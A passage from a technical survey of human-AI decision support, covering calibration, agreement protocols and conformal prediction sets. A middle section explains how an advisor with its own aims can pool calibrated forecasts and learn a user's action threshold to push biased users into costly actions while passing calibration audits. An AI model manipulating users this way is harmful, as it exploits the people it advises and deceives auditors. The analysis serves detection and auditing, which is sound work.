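rounds. This is 100 with both parameters at 0.1, and the exact bound adds one round. The number of possible outcomes does not matter, whereas the bound for exchanged numbers grows in proportion to it. For a forecast over seven skin conditions, it would be 7,000 rounds. The amount of data needed also falls. For a binary event and two actions it is of order 320,000 cases, or about 13 years at 100 parts per working day.

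However, the precision of 0.1 is measured in payoffs here. For a person with $t = 0.9$, acting is never worth more than 0.1 above holding back. An advisor that is certain a part will fail would therefore count as agreeing with a technician who puts the chance of failure at 85% and refuses to replace the part. Catching such mistakes would require a precision of about 0.01, and the bound would again be about 1,000 rounds.

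This version also brings back the assumption that people best-respond, this time to their own beliefs. Suppose the person with $t = 0.9$ who waits for 0.97 has a calibrated belief of 0.95. The advisor recommends acting and the person answers "hold back", which lowers the average payoff by 0.05. The belief is correct, but the answer is not the best response to it. The advisor can still learn from past cases what this person's "hold back" tends to mean. But if it keeps recommending action and the person keeps refusing, they may never agree.

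### When agreement does not combine what both know

Two parties can agree immediately and still miss something they could have worked out together. Suppose a machine fails exactly when one of two valves is open and the other is closed, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The advisor sees one valve and the technician sees the other. Both give a calibrated forecast of 0.5 for failure, so they agree and stop there. If the advisor and technician had told each other whether their valves were open, they would have known for certain whether the machine would fail.

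*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result leaves open when the parties can reach agreement efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. Conversation calibration addresses efficiency. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses accuracy by comparing the final forecasts with the best rule that uses both parties' information.

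Their theorem has two conditions. The condition on behaviour is that each party has no conversation swap regret. This means that, among all the cases in which a party received a given $p$ and answered a given $m$, no rule from a chosen class, applied to the party's own information, has a lower squared error than the answer $m$. For example, if the class consists of linear formulas, a technician must have used the noise, temperature and vibration well enough that no linear formula combining them would have done better in any of these groups of cases.

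This condition is weaker than Bayesian rationality but stronger than conversation calibration. If the class of rules includes giving the same number every time, no conversation swap regret implies conversation calibration, because otherwise the group's true frequency would be a better answer than $m$. *Collaborative Prediction* also shows that low external regret is not enough. A sequence of forecasts can do at least as well overall as both parties' rules and still do worse than a rule that uses their joint information.

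The other condition is that whenever some rule based on both parties' information predicts better than a constant, some rule based on one party's information alone also does, if only slightly. The valves violate this condition because knowing about only one valve doesn't help predict failure. Linear rules with bounded coefficients satisfy it for any data. The condition is weaker than the assumption that the parties' information is substitutes, which the theorem about several competing advisors requires.

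If both conditions hold and the conversations are long enough, the average squared error of the final forecasts exceeds that of the best joint rule by an amount that goes to zero as the number of cases grows. For linear rules, an efficient algorithm achieves this. *Collaborative Prediction* gives an example in which the best forecasts from each party's information, and from both together, are all linear, but no way of combining the two separate forecasts matches the joint one. An interface that merges one number from the person with one from the AI can therefore be less accurate than the best joint rule, even when the conversation protocol would match it.

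### Why an action can carry too little information

An action reveals which side of a threshold the speaker's forecast is on, but not how far it is from the threshold. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be lost. In its simplest example, retold here with warning lights, two agents each see one of two lights. A repair is the right choice unless both lights are off, which happens 22% of the time. The other three combinations each happen 26% of the time.

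An agent whose light is on knows that a repair is right. An agent whose light is off still gives a repair a probability of $0.26/0.48$, or 54%, of being right. Both therefore recommend a repair whatever they see, and they are right 78% of the time. If the first agent instead sends its probability that a repair is right, it sends either 100% or 54%. The other agent then knows whether the first agent's light is on and can always choose correctly.

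The loss can persist over many rounds. In a longer example, successive clues alternate between the agents, and each clue makes sense only together with all the earlier ones. When the agents exchange probabilities, each message adds one clue, because a probability can encode everything revealed so far. But when they exchange recommended actions and the first clue matters more than the second, every message repeats the first clue, however long they talk. In a version with three clues, agents who exchange actions choose differently from fully informed ones a quarter of the time. These are close decisions, so the agents who exchange actions are right only slightly less often, 70% of the time instead of 72.5%.

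Agents who exchange actions can agree quickly because they have not noticed what they disagree about, so the smaller bound on the number of rounds is not a reason to prefer exchanging actions.

### Correcting a distorted message

Probabilities lose their advantage if the sender distorts them. Shi and colleagues model two distortions together. If the speaker's correct probability is $p_k$ and the previous message was $p_{k-1}$, the speaker reports

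$$\hat p_k = \tfrac12 + c\,(p_k - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12).$$

A speaker is overconfident if $c$ is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. $\lambda$ measures how far the report leans towards what the other party just said. For example, with $c = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a speaker who hears 60% and should answer 70% reports 85%.

Even a consistent distortion can mislead a listener who takes the report at face value. In the three-clue example, suppose the first message was 70%, so the next should be 85% or 55%. An underconfident speaker with $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$ who means 85% reports 67.5%. The listener assumes the closer of the two possible values, 55%, and draws the wrong conclusion about the second clue, which happens half the time.

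A program can correct the distortion by learning from past conversations with known outcomes. For example, if the event occurred in 70% of the cases in which the speaker heard 60% and reported 85%, the program passes on 70%. In practice, it fits a smooth function of the report and the previous message. Shi and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the correct probability for any $c$ above 0 and any $\lambda$, and that the corrected messages are conversation-calibrated. Unlike the corrected display for probability weighting, this method does not require the formula for the distortion.

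The correction works only if, after any given previous message, different correct probabilities lead to different reports. If a person says "60%" both when they should say 55% and when they should say 65%, the program cannot distinguish the two cases and can only pass on the average. Similarly, no rule could recover a language model's confidence from wording that barely reflected it.

### Results with language-model agents

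Shi and colleagues tested the correction on pairs of AI agents that each saw half the cells of a maze. The agents exchanged four messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. When the agents were small neural networks trained for the task, sending probabilities worked better than sending actions. Performance collapsed when the researchers made the probabilities miscalibrated overall and also shifted them towards the previous message. A correction based on the current and previous messages recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

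The researchers also tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) on 30 mazes with ten attempts each. Stated probabilities were no more useful than actions for three of the models and only slightly more useful for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then fitted a correction to the probabilities on 100 other mazes. With this correction, every model's average success rate after four rounds was at least twice the rate with uncorrected probabilities.

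Much of this gain may come simply from favouring down and right, since the goal was always at the bottom right and the correct move was one of those two 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction was slightly better after several rounds. Success stayed far below that of the small trained networks.

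Longer messages did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent their full responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. This gives some support for using short numerical messages, at least between these models.

None of these data come from people. A person might distort their messages less consistently than a language model, or change how they report after noticing that a program alters their numbers. Fitting a correction for one person also takes many conversations with known outcomes, whereas the researchers could run a model as often as they liked.

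Correcting a person's messages also does not correct their final action. In the maze experiments, the program automatically made the move with the highest corrected probability, so the agents could not ignore the correction, but a technician can. Suppose a program changes the technician's 0.43 to 0.33 before it reaches the advisor, and the advisor confirms 0.33. If the technician still believes 0.43, they replace the part, just as they would have without the correction. Even agreement on the number may not be enough, since the person who waits for 0.97 can fully accept the advisor's 0.95 and still refuse to act.

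## An advisor with its own aims and a biased reader

So far, only the drug companies that compete to advise a doctor have had a stake in what the person does. But a company that runs an advisor may profit from a particular action, for instance if it sells the parts that a technician replaces. Calibration limits what such a company can do, but it does not require the forecasts to be as informative as possible, so the company can choose which cases to group under the same forecast. A best responder still does at least as well as without advice, but a person who acts too readily can do worse than without it, even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

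### Pooling cases under one forecast

Suppose 30 of every 100 parts are about to fail and the company knows which ones. The technician's threshold is 0.5, so without advice they would never replace a part and would earn 0. With truthful forecasts of 0 and 1, they would replace the 30 failing parts and earn 0.15 per round.

The company wants as many replacements as possible. It can forecast 0.5 for the 30 failing parts and 30 of the sound ones, and 0 for the other 40. Half of the 60 parts fail and none of the other 40 do, so the forecasts are exactly calibrated. If the technician replaces a part when indifferent, they replace all 60 and earn 0, which is no worse than without advice.

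These numbers match the standard example in Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011 to study how an informed party should reveal information to influence someone else's choice. In the version given in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get a conviction in 60% of cases.

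Now suppose the technician acts on any forecast of at least 0.4, although the right threshold is still 0.5. The company can mix 45 sound parts with the 30 failing ones and give all 75 a forecast of 0.4. The technician replaces all 75 and loses 0.1 on each on average, or 0.075 per round. The calibration error is again zero. In general, if a person acts from a forecast of $s$, which must be above 0.3 here, the company pools at $s$. The person then acts in a share $0.3/s$ of rounds and earns

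$$0.3\left(1-\frac{t}{s}\right).$$

In the table, the right threshold is always 0.5 and the company picks the forecasts that lead to the most replacements. The lower forecast is always 0.

| How the person responds | Higher forecast | Share of rounds with action | Person earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts from 0.4 | 0.40 | 75% | −0.075 |
| Best-responds | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| Acts from 0.6 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.050 |
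| Quantal response, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.68 | 38% | 0.065 |

The person who waits for 0.6 earns more than the best responder, because the company has to make more convincing forecasts. The person with $t = 0.9$ who waits for 0.97 also gains. If half of all parts fail, this person earns 0.036 per round, while a best responder earns nothing. But if 95% of parts fail and the company wants fewer replacements, perhaps because it pays for them under a warranty, it can forecast 0.95 every time. The person then never acts and loses the 0.05 per round that a best responder would earn.

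Probability weighting makes people vulnerable when probabilities are low. A person with $t = 0.1$ who treats small probabilities as larger than stated might act once the forecast reaches about 0.045. If 3% of parts fail, a company that pools parts at a forecast of 0.045 gets this person to replace two thirds of all parts and lose 0.037 per round. People who follow AI advice too readily for other reasons, as some physicians in the diagnosis trials may have done, could be vulnerable in the same way.

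### What calibration rules out

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) works out exactly how much freedom calibration leaves the forecaster. In the model, the person compares past forecasts with outcomes. If the calibration error is within a tolerance that shrinks over time, the person believes the new forecast and best-responds to it. Otherwise, the forecaster incurs a penalty for that round.

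They prove that a forecaster who passes this test can average truthful forecasts together but cannot move them further apart. In their example, the weather is the same as the day before 80% of the time, so the truthful forecasts of rain are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who randomly mixes some of the wet and dry cases can announce 60% and 40% instead and still be calibrated, but one who announces 100% and 0% would fail the test.

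Their main theorem is that if the penalty is high enough, the most an informed forecaster can earn in the long run is the payoff from the corresponding persuasion problem. Because the calibration test makes its forecasts credible, the forecaster doesn't have to commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, unlike the informed party in the usual theory of persuasion.

The forecaster's aim need not concern a particular action. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform whose truthful forecasts are 5% and 95%. Users spend more time on the platform when forecasts are vague, but precise forecasts improve its reputation. For some weights on these two goals, the calibrated policy that serves the platform best is to announce 15% and 85%. One time in nine, it announces the figure on the opposite side from its own estimate, so a user sometimes sees 85% when that estimate is 5%.

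Jain and Perchet confirm that in their model, too, a best responder to calibrated forecasts has no regret, even when regret is measured separately over the rounds that share a forecast. Yet the technician who best-responds to forecasts of 0 and 0.5 earns 0 instead of 0.15. Regret does not include this loss because it does not account for the better forecasts that the company withheld.

A company that knows less can pool less. Suppose its truthful forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, so the average is still 0.3. If it announced each one, the technician who acts from 0.4 would have a response loss of only 0.008 per round and would earn 0 on average. If it instead announces 0.4 whenever the truthful forecast is at least 0.2, the same technician acts in two thirds of the rounds and loses 0.067 per round. The technician makes the same mistake in both cases, but pooling makes the loss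 about eight times as large because every action now follows a forecast of 0.4, which is where this technician's actions lose the most.

Full calibration still offers some protection to people who deviate. In the original example, the technician who acts from 0.4 loses at most 0.075 per round with full calibration. Decision calibration for the correct threshold of 0.5 allows a much larger loss. Suppose the company forecasts 0.4 for all 70 sound parts and 5 failing ones, and 0 for the other 25 failing parts. These forecasts are decision-calibrated because they are all below 0.5 and their average of 0.3 equals the overall failure rate. The technician replaces 75 parts, only 5 of which were about to fail, and loses 0.325 per round.

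Full calibration adds no such protection for a best responder. Merging the forecasts that share a best response makes decision-calibrated forecasts fully calibrated, and the person still acts the same way. Tang and colleagues show that the forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Their algorithm learns from past data by repeatedly improving the forecaster's payoff and penalizing the largest violation of decision calibration. For a single best responder, it does nearly as well as a forecaster who knows the true distribution and chooses from the same set of models. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how many different cases can occur.

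The advisor's aims can be benign. Tang and colleagues mention a government agency whose climate forecasts encourage farmers to plant a greater variety of crops.

### An allowance for calibration error

Auditors must tolerate some calibration error, since even truthful forecasts do not match the outcomes exactly in a finite log. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how a forecaster would use this tolerance. In their model, the person always trusts the forecast, and the forecaster can have an expected calibration error of up to $\varepsilon$.

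In the technician's example, the answer takes one line. Suppose a best responder with $t = 0.5$ acts in a share $A$ of rounds. The forecasts in those rounds are at least 0.5, but at most 30% of all rounds can contain a failure. The calibration error is therefore at least $0.5A - 0.3$, so

$$A \le 0.6 + 2\varepsilon.$$

The company reaches this limit by announcing 0.5 for a group in which slightly fewer than half the parts fail. The technician then loses exactly $\varepsilon$ per round. With an allowance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the technician replaces 62% of the parts. In a log of 400 rounds, the failure rate in that group would be 48% instead of the announced 50%, a gap of only half a standard error.

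With an allowance of 0.075, the company gets a best responder to act 75% of the time at a loss of 0.075, the same result as with perfect calibration and a technician who acts on forecasts of 0.4 or higher. The technician's bias therefore lets the company induce as much action as a calibration error of 0.075 would. Feng and Tang prove more generally that giving miscalibrated forecasts to a trusting person is equivalent to persuading someone whose beliefs are biased by an amount that depends on the signal. If the person is biased and the auditor also allows an error, the two effects add up. With an allowance of 0.01, this technician would replace 77.5% of the parts and lose 0.0875 per round.

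Feng and Tang also describe the best use of the allowance for a forecaster whose payoff depends only on the forecast and the action it causes. High forecasts are too high, low ones are too low, and those in between are exactly calibrated. They note that ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern, so it is not evidence of manipulation. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best forecasts, so computational difficulty would not stop a company from using the allowance this way.

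### When small deviations matter little

Chen and Lin study a person who takes an action within $\gamma$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. They ask how much the informed party's best achievable payoff can change, whether the person's deviations help it or hurt it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu_{\min}\Delta} + \delta.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely outcome, and $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which the best action beats any other when the outcome is known. In the technician's example, $\mu_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 0.5$. If the technician acts on forecasts of 0.49 or higher, so that $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound allows the share of replacements to change by 6.7 percentage points. The actual increase is 1.2 points, and the technician loses 0.006 per round. If the technician acts on forecasts of 0.4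 or higher, the bound is 67 points and the actual increase is 15 points.

To prove that a company can cope with deviations that hurt it, Chen and Lin make its forecasts slightly more informative. With a small probability, the company recommends the action that is best for the person instead of the one its original policy would recommend. Following the recommendation is then clearly better than ignoring it, so a person who only roughly best-responds still follows it.

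The bound requires each action to be the unique best one for some outcome. Without this condition, a tiny deviation can matter a great deal. In Chen and Lin's example, the action the informed party wants never benefits the person, but it does no harm when one of two equally likely outcomes occurs. The informed party gets a payoff of 1/2 if the person breaks this tie in its favour, and nothing otherwise. Such cases are unusual. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) cites a result that persuasion is generically robust to how people break ties.

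Random errors can even help the person. In the table, the quantal responder with a precision of 10 earns 0.065 per round, while the best responder earns nothing. The quantal responder would act only half the time at a forecast of 0.5, so the company does better to pool fewer sound parts with the failing ones and announce about 0.68. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) proves that the informed party's best policy reveals less to a more rational person when the decision has two actions and the informed party cares only about which one is taken.

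They also show that an informed party that doesn't know how noisy the person is can always achieve at least half of what the best policy for the person's actual precision would. To do so, it uses the policy for a best responder that pools the favourable cases and reveals each of the others truthfully. Pooling the unfavourable cases too works equally well against a best responder, but has no such guarantee against a noisy person. In the example, announcing 0 and 0.5 to the quantal responder leads to replacements in 30% of rounds, compared with 38% for the best forecasts. But if the informed party's payoff also depends on the outcome, no single policy comes within a fixed factor of the best one for every level of precision.

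The formal guarantee is weak for a person whose choices are noisy. Tang and colleagues extend their algorithm to quantal responders, but their bound on swap regret includes the same response-loss term as Roth and Shi's, $(\ln m + 1)/\lambda$ for $m$ actions and precision $\lambda$. With two actions and a precision of 10, this term is 0.17, more than the 0.15 that perfect information is worth to the technician.

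### Learning how the person deviates

The company can pool at 0.4 only if it knows that this technician starts acting at 0.4. Much of the theory assumes this knowledge. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), for example, uses a model by de Clippel and Zhang (2022) in which people behave as if they work out the correct probability and then distort it, and the informed party knows the distortion.

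*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company could instead learn a person's bias from their actions. In the model, the person's belief moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the base rate to the forecast. In the technician's example, this person acts when the forecast is at least $0.3 + 0.2/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they act only on forecasts of at least 0.7 and earn 0.086 per round from the company's best forecasts. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.29, they don't act even on a forecast of 1, so they earn nothing.

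The company can find the cutoff by announcing a forecast in the middle of the range where the cutoff could lie, seeing whether the person acts, and repeating the test on the half of the range that fits the response. If the range starts at 0.3 to 1, ten tests are enough to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. The company can choose the pooled cases so that every test forecast is calibrated.

A better method takes into account that announcing a number just below the cutoff does far more harm than announcing one just above it. If the cutoff is 0.5, announcing 0.52 reduces the share of replacements from 60% to 58%, while announcing 0.48 reduces it to zero. Pan and colleagues therefore approach the cutoff from above in small steps, and use much smaller steps after each refusal. The company's total loss from not knowing the bias then grows only like $\log\log T$, compared with $\log T$ for halving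 the range, and they prove that no method achieves a better rate. They restrict $\alpha$ to at most 1, which excludes the technician whose cutoff is 0.4, but halving the range would find that cutoff too.

A person who underreacts to one forecast may still act after several. With $\alpha = 0.2$, conclusive evidence that a part will fail raises the technician's belief from 0.3 to only 0.44. If a second piece of conclusive evidence again moves them a fifth of the way to certainty, their belief reaches 0.55 and they act. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that informed parties can gain by spreading information over several signals when people update cautiously in this way.

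### What a log of actions would show

These results are theoretical, and none of the works documents a deployed advisor that pools its forecasts to exploit its users' biases. An auditor looking for this would need more than the usual log of forecasts and outcomes. In the log for the technician who acts on forecasts of 0.4 or higher, no parts failed after a forecast of 0 and 40% failed after a forecast of 0.4, so the auditor would find no calibration error and no regret for any best responder.

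The loss becomes visible when the technician's actions are included. In 400 rounds, the technician replaces 300 parts, of which 120 were about to fail. With a threshold of 0.5, replacing parts is worthwhile only if at least half of those replaced were about to fail. The actual rate, 40%, is about 3.5 standard errors below that, and never replacing a part would have earned 30 more in total.

This calculation requires the person's utility. If the technician's threshold were really 0.4, every action would be a best response and there would be no loss, but the log would be identical, so the auditor cannot tell from the technician's choices whether there was a loss. For machine parts, the auditor could estimate the threshold from the costs of replacement and failure. It would be much harder to estimate the threshold of a patient deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects. The company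 has an easier task because it only needs to know the forecast at which the person starts to act, not the one at which they should.

Even a clear loss does not show that the company caused it. An honest advisor whose model is too weak to separate the 30 failing parts from 45 of the sound ones would also announce 0.4 for all 75. To distinguish a weak model from deliberate pooling, the auditor needs the model's estimates before pooling, or enough data about the parts to test whether failures within the 0.4 group were predictable. The auditor could also submit the same case under the profiles of two users with different cutoffs. If the forecast changes to match each user's cutoff, a weak model alone does not explain the change. A display that corrects for each user's probability weighting would also vary between users, but the underlying recorded forecast would stay the same.

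An auditor can also limit the company's gain without proving intent, by keeping the person's regret low. In the technician's example, a person who acts in a share $A$ of rounds would gain at least $0.5A - 0.3$ per round by never acting. So if their external regret is at most $\rho$ per round, they act in at most a share $0.6 + 2\rho$ of rounds, whatever forecasts the company sends.

With more than two actions, low external regret is not enough. Jain and Perchet show this for a person who ignores the stated probabilities and, after each of two labels, takes the action that has earned the most after that label so far. In the first half of the game, the company uses one label when the event has a 20% chance and the other when it has an 80% chance. In the second half it swaps the labels, and the person adapts too slowly. The company earns about 2.55 per round, compared with at most 2 from calibrated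 forecasts to a best responder. The person has no external regret in the long run, but their swap regret is about 1.2 per round, on payoffs that range from 0 to 8. If the labels were the numbers 20% and 80%, a calibration check would also detect this scheme, since the event follows each label half the time over the whole game.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that if the person's swap regret per round is small, the informed party can earn at most a proportionally small amount more than it would from a best responder. This holds even if the informed party knows how the person learns and changes its own strategy over time. An auditor who knows the person's utility and has a log of actions and outcomes can compute swap regret directly. But the theorem assumes that the person has no private information, so it doesn't cover a technician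 who also listens for a grinding noise. Earlier work found games in which an informed party can exploit a privately informed learner despite low swap regret.

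## Interfaces that restrict choices or learn the response

The repairs described so far either correct for a known bias or ask the person to respond in some other prescribed way. Two newer designs try to avoid assuming how people will respond. The first shows a set of plausible answers instead of a probability. It guarantees how often the set contains the truth, whatever the person does with it, but guarantees little about the person's final decision. The second learns from past data how people respond to each way of presenting advice, and a program then decides what to show them. This guarantees a good average result, but only while people keep responding as they did in the data.

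### How a set comes to contain the truth

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to several diagnoses, and the interface should show a short list that contains the right one for 90% of patients. The usual method, conformal prediction, works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. The designer takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. The designer then finds the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

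If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, which puts the diagnosis on the list. A poor model achieves the same coverage with longer lists.

The 90% coverage is an average over patients. If coverage is 95% for the four fifths of patients with typical symptoms and 70% for the rest, the average is 90%. A doctor who can see that a patient is atypical should therefore trust the list less than its stated coverage suggests.

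### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues object that a person with known payoffs cannot work out what to do from a prediction set, as they could from a calibrated probability, because the set does not show which of its members are more credible. In their example, conditions A, B and C have base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the interface shows the set {B, C}. With 95% coverage, one reader might divide the 95% in proportion to the base rates, which gives 63% for B and 32% for C, while another might treat B and C as equally likely. The right probabilities depend on how often each condition occurs when this particular set appears, which a reader cannot learn from the coverage rate.

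A prediction set can leave out all the information a person needs for a decision. In the ten-round example, the forecasts are 0.2 and 0.6 and the person's threshold is 0.4. Sets with 95% coverage must contain both "failure" and "no failure" in every round, because dropping "failure" at a forecast of 0.2 would make the set wrong in a tenth of all rounds. The person learns nothing from these sets and loses the 0.1 per round that the forecasts were worth. With 90% coverage, the set contains only "no failure" at a forecast of 0.2 and both answers at 0.6. Someone who has learned to act when the set contains both answers gains 0.1 per round again.

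A cautious person would instead never act in this example. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and co-authors about people who know only the coverage rate and want to guard against bad outcomes. Their best strategy is to choose the action whose worst payoff over the prediction set is highest. Here every set contains "no failure", so acting could always lose 0.4.

Sets may still help people whose attention is limited. Someone choosing among about 1,000 labels for an image cannot consider them all, but a short list lets them focus on a few. In interviews and experiments that Hullman and colleagues review, some people used the set this way, while others chose an answer on their own and then checked whether it was in the set.

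### Forcing the choice to lie in the set

If people do not know when to depart from a prediction set, an interface can require them to choose from it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict interface of this kind with a lenient one that encouraged people to choose from the set but let them pick any label. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about natural images and were more accurate with the strict interface.

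With the strict interface, a set that misses the truth guarantees a wrong answer. Accuracy is therefore the coverage rate times the share of correct choices when the truth is in the set. If someone working alone is right 70% of the time, sets with 95% coverage improve their accuracy only if they choose correctly from at least 74% of the sets that contain the truth. Smaller sets make the choice easier but miss the truth more often.

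Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best coverage rate by trial, without a model of how people choose. They assume that a person who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Raising the coverage rate can only add answers to a set, so one choice gives information about many rates. A correct choice implies that the person would also have succeeded with every smaller set that contains the right answer and failed with every one that doesn't. A wrong choice from a set that contains the right answer implies that the person would also have failed with every larger set. Using these inferences gives an exponential improvement in regret over a standard algorithm that learns only about the rate it tries.

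The data supported a version of the assumption that concerns average success rates. The version for individual choices is harder to check, because nobody can judge the same image afresh with two different sets of options. That version could fail if an extra option helps a person notice something. For example, seeing "wolf" on the list might make them look again at an animal they took for a husky.

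These experiments measured accuracy, which treats all errors alike. A doctor for whom missing a melanoma is far worse than doing a needless biopsy might want melanoma to stay on the list at a 5% probability, even if dropping it would raise the share of correct diagnoses. The participants also had no evidence like that a doctor gets from talking with a patient. An expert who knows from such evidence that the answer is outside the set cannot choose it on a strict interface.

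### Narrowing actions over time

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, they chose one of the burning tiles on a map, and the interface faded out the tiles they were not allowed to select.

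An AI agent trained on the game gives each available action a score, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose the best action or any other whose score, plus a small random bonus, is within $w$ of the best score. Suppose the scores are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with $w = 0.2$. A bonus of 0.05 leaves the player two actions, while a bonus of 0.25 leaves three. At $w = 1$ the player can choose any action, and at $w = 0$ with almost no randomness the AI effectively makes the choice.

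The random bonus limits how much a small change in $w$ can affect the average result. An algorithm can therefore test a few values, discard the parts of the range that do much worse than the best so far, and test the rest more finely. However, the proven limit is very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the game discounts each later step by 1%, the total must lie between −100 and 100. Yet with a bonus of typical size 0.1, under the proven limit a change of 0.01 in $w$ could change that total by about 1,600. The algorithm can be efficient in practice only if the true effect is far smaller.

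Players with the system scored about 30% higher than players on their own and more than 2% higher than the AI agent. Most of the gain over unaided play came from the AI, which was much better at the game than they were. The margin over the AI shows that people improved on its choices when the system limited them to reasonable alternatives. The radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not, on average, improve on them.

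Using a single value of $w$ or a single coverage rate for all users can also help some and harm others. Suppose a restriction raises the accuracy of novices from 60% to 80% but lowers that of experts from 95% to 85%. If four fifths of the users are novices, average accuracy rises from 67% to 81%, so a system tuned for average accuracy restricts the experts too.

### Keeping what the person got right

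A set can also build on the person's judgment. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person first proposes a set of answers and the AI returns a revised one. If the person's set contains the correct answer, the AI must keep the probability of dropping that answer to at most $\varepsilon$. If the person's set misses the correct answer, the AI must add it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

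The smallest sets that meet both constraints use two cut-offs on the AI's probabilities. For example, the AI might keep any diagnosis the doctor listed if its probability is at least 5%, and add any other diagnosis if its probability is at least 40%. To find the cut-offs, the designer splits past cases by whether the person's set contained the correct answer and applies the conformal method to each group.

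This calibration fails if people change how they propose answers. A doctor who learns that the AI will fill the gaps might list fewer diagnoses, so new cases would no longer resemble the past ones. The problem is worse in a conversation because the AI's first reply affects what the person says next. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the cut-offs after every case.

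In each round of their protocol, the person sends a set of candidate answers and a message, and the AI replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop, and the correct answer then becomes known. Unlike the agreement protocols, this one does not require the person to report probabilities, calibrated or not.

Users can define when the person "had" the right answer, for example when it was in the person's latest set, in their last two sets, or in any set so far. In the experiments, the AI made a harm error if it omitted the right answer in any round where the person's current set contained it. It made a complementarity error if both the person's last set and the AI's last set lacked the right answer.

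Let $b_t$ be the cut-off for answers the person listed, so that in case $t$ the AI keeps those with a score of at most $b_t$. The score is again 1 minus the AI's probability. Let $E_t$ be 1 if the AI makes a harm error in that case and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$b_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; b_t + \eta\,(E_t - \varepsilon)\}.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a target $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, each error raises the cut-off by 0.0475 and each case without an error lowers it by 0.0025. These changes cancel out when one case in 20 has an error. A separate cut-off for answers the person did not list follows the same rule with the target $\delta$.

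### What the set guarantee covers

The proof adds up the updates, which shows that the number of harm errors in $T$ cases is at most $\varepsilon T + b_{T+1}/\eta$ if the cut-off starts at 0. Scores never exceed 1, so once the cut-off reaches 1 the AI keeps everything the person lists and cannot make a harm error. The cut-off therefore never rises above $1+\eta$, and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

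This holds for any person, any model and any sequence of cases. With $\eta = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.021 after 1,000 cases. After 20 cases it is 1.05, so someone who uses the system only 20 times has no guarantee.

The bound is weaker than the single-round constraints because it limits errors as a share of all cases. If the person lists the truth in only 20% of cases, a target of 5% allows the AI to drop it in a quarter of those. Similarly, if the person's last set lacks the truth in half of all cases, a complementarity target of 0.5 allows the AI to miss the truth in all of those. In their single-round paper, Noorani and colleagues avoid this problem by updating each cut-off only in the cases it concerns.

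The theorem also does not limit the size of the sets or require the AI's probabilities to be informative. Suppose an AI gives every answer the same probability, the person always lists the truth, and the step size $\eta$ is 10. After one harm error, the cut-off is so high that the AI keeps all of the person's answers for about 19 cases. It then drops them all, makes another error and starts again. The error rate is the promised 5%, although the sets contain no information. Useful sets depend on a good model and a sensible step size.

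The theorem also does not cover the person's final decision. The AI can offer a set that contains the correct answer and four tempting wrong ones, and the person may pick one of the wrong ones. The guarantee would hold even if the person ignored every set or always chose an answer outside it.

### What people did with the sets

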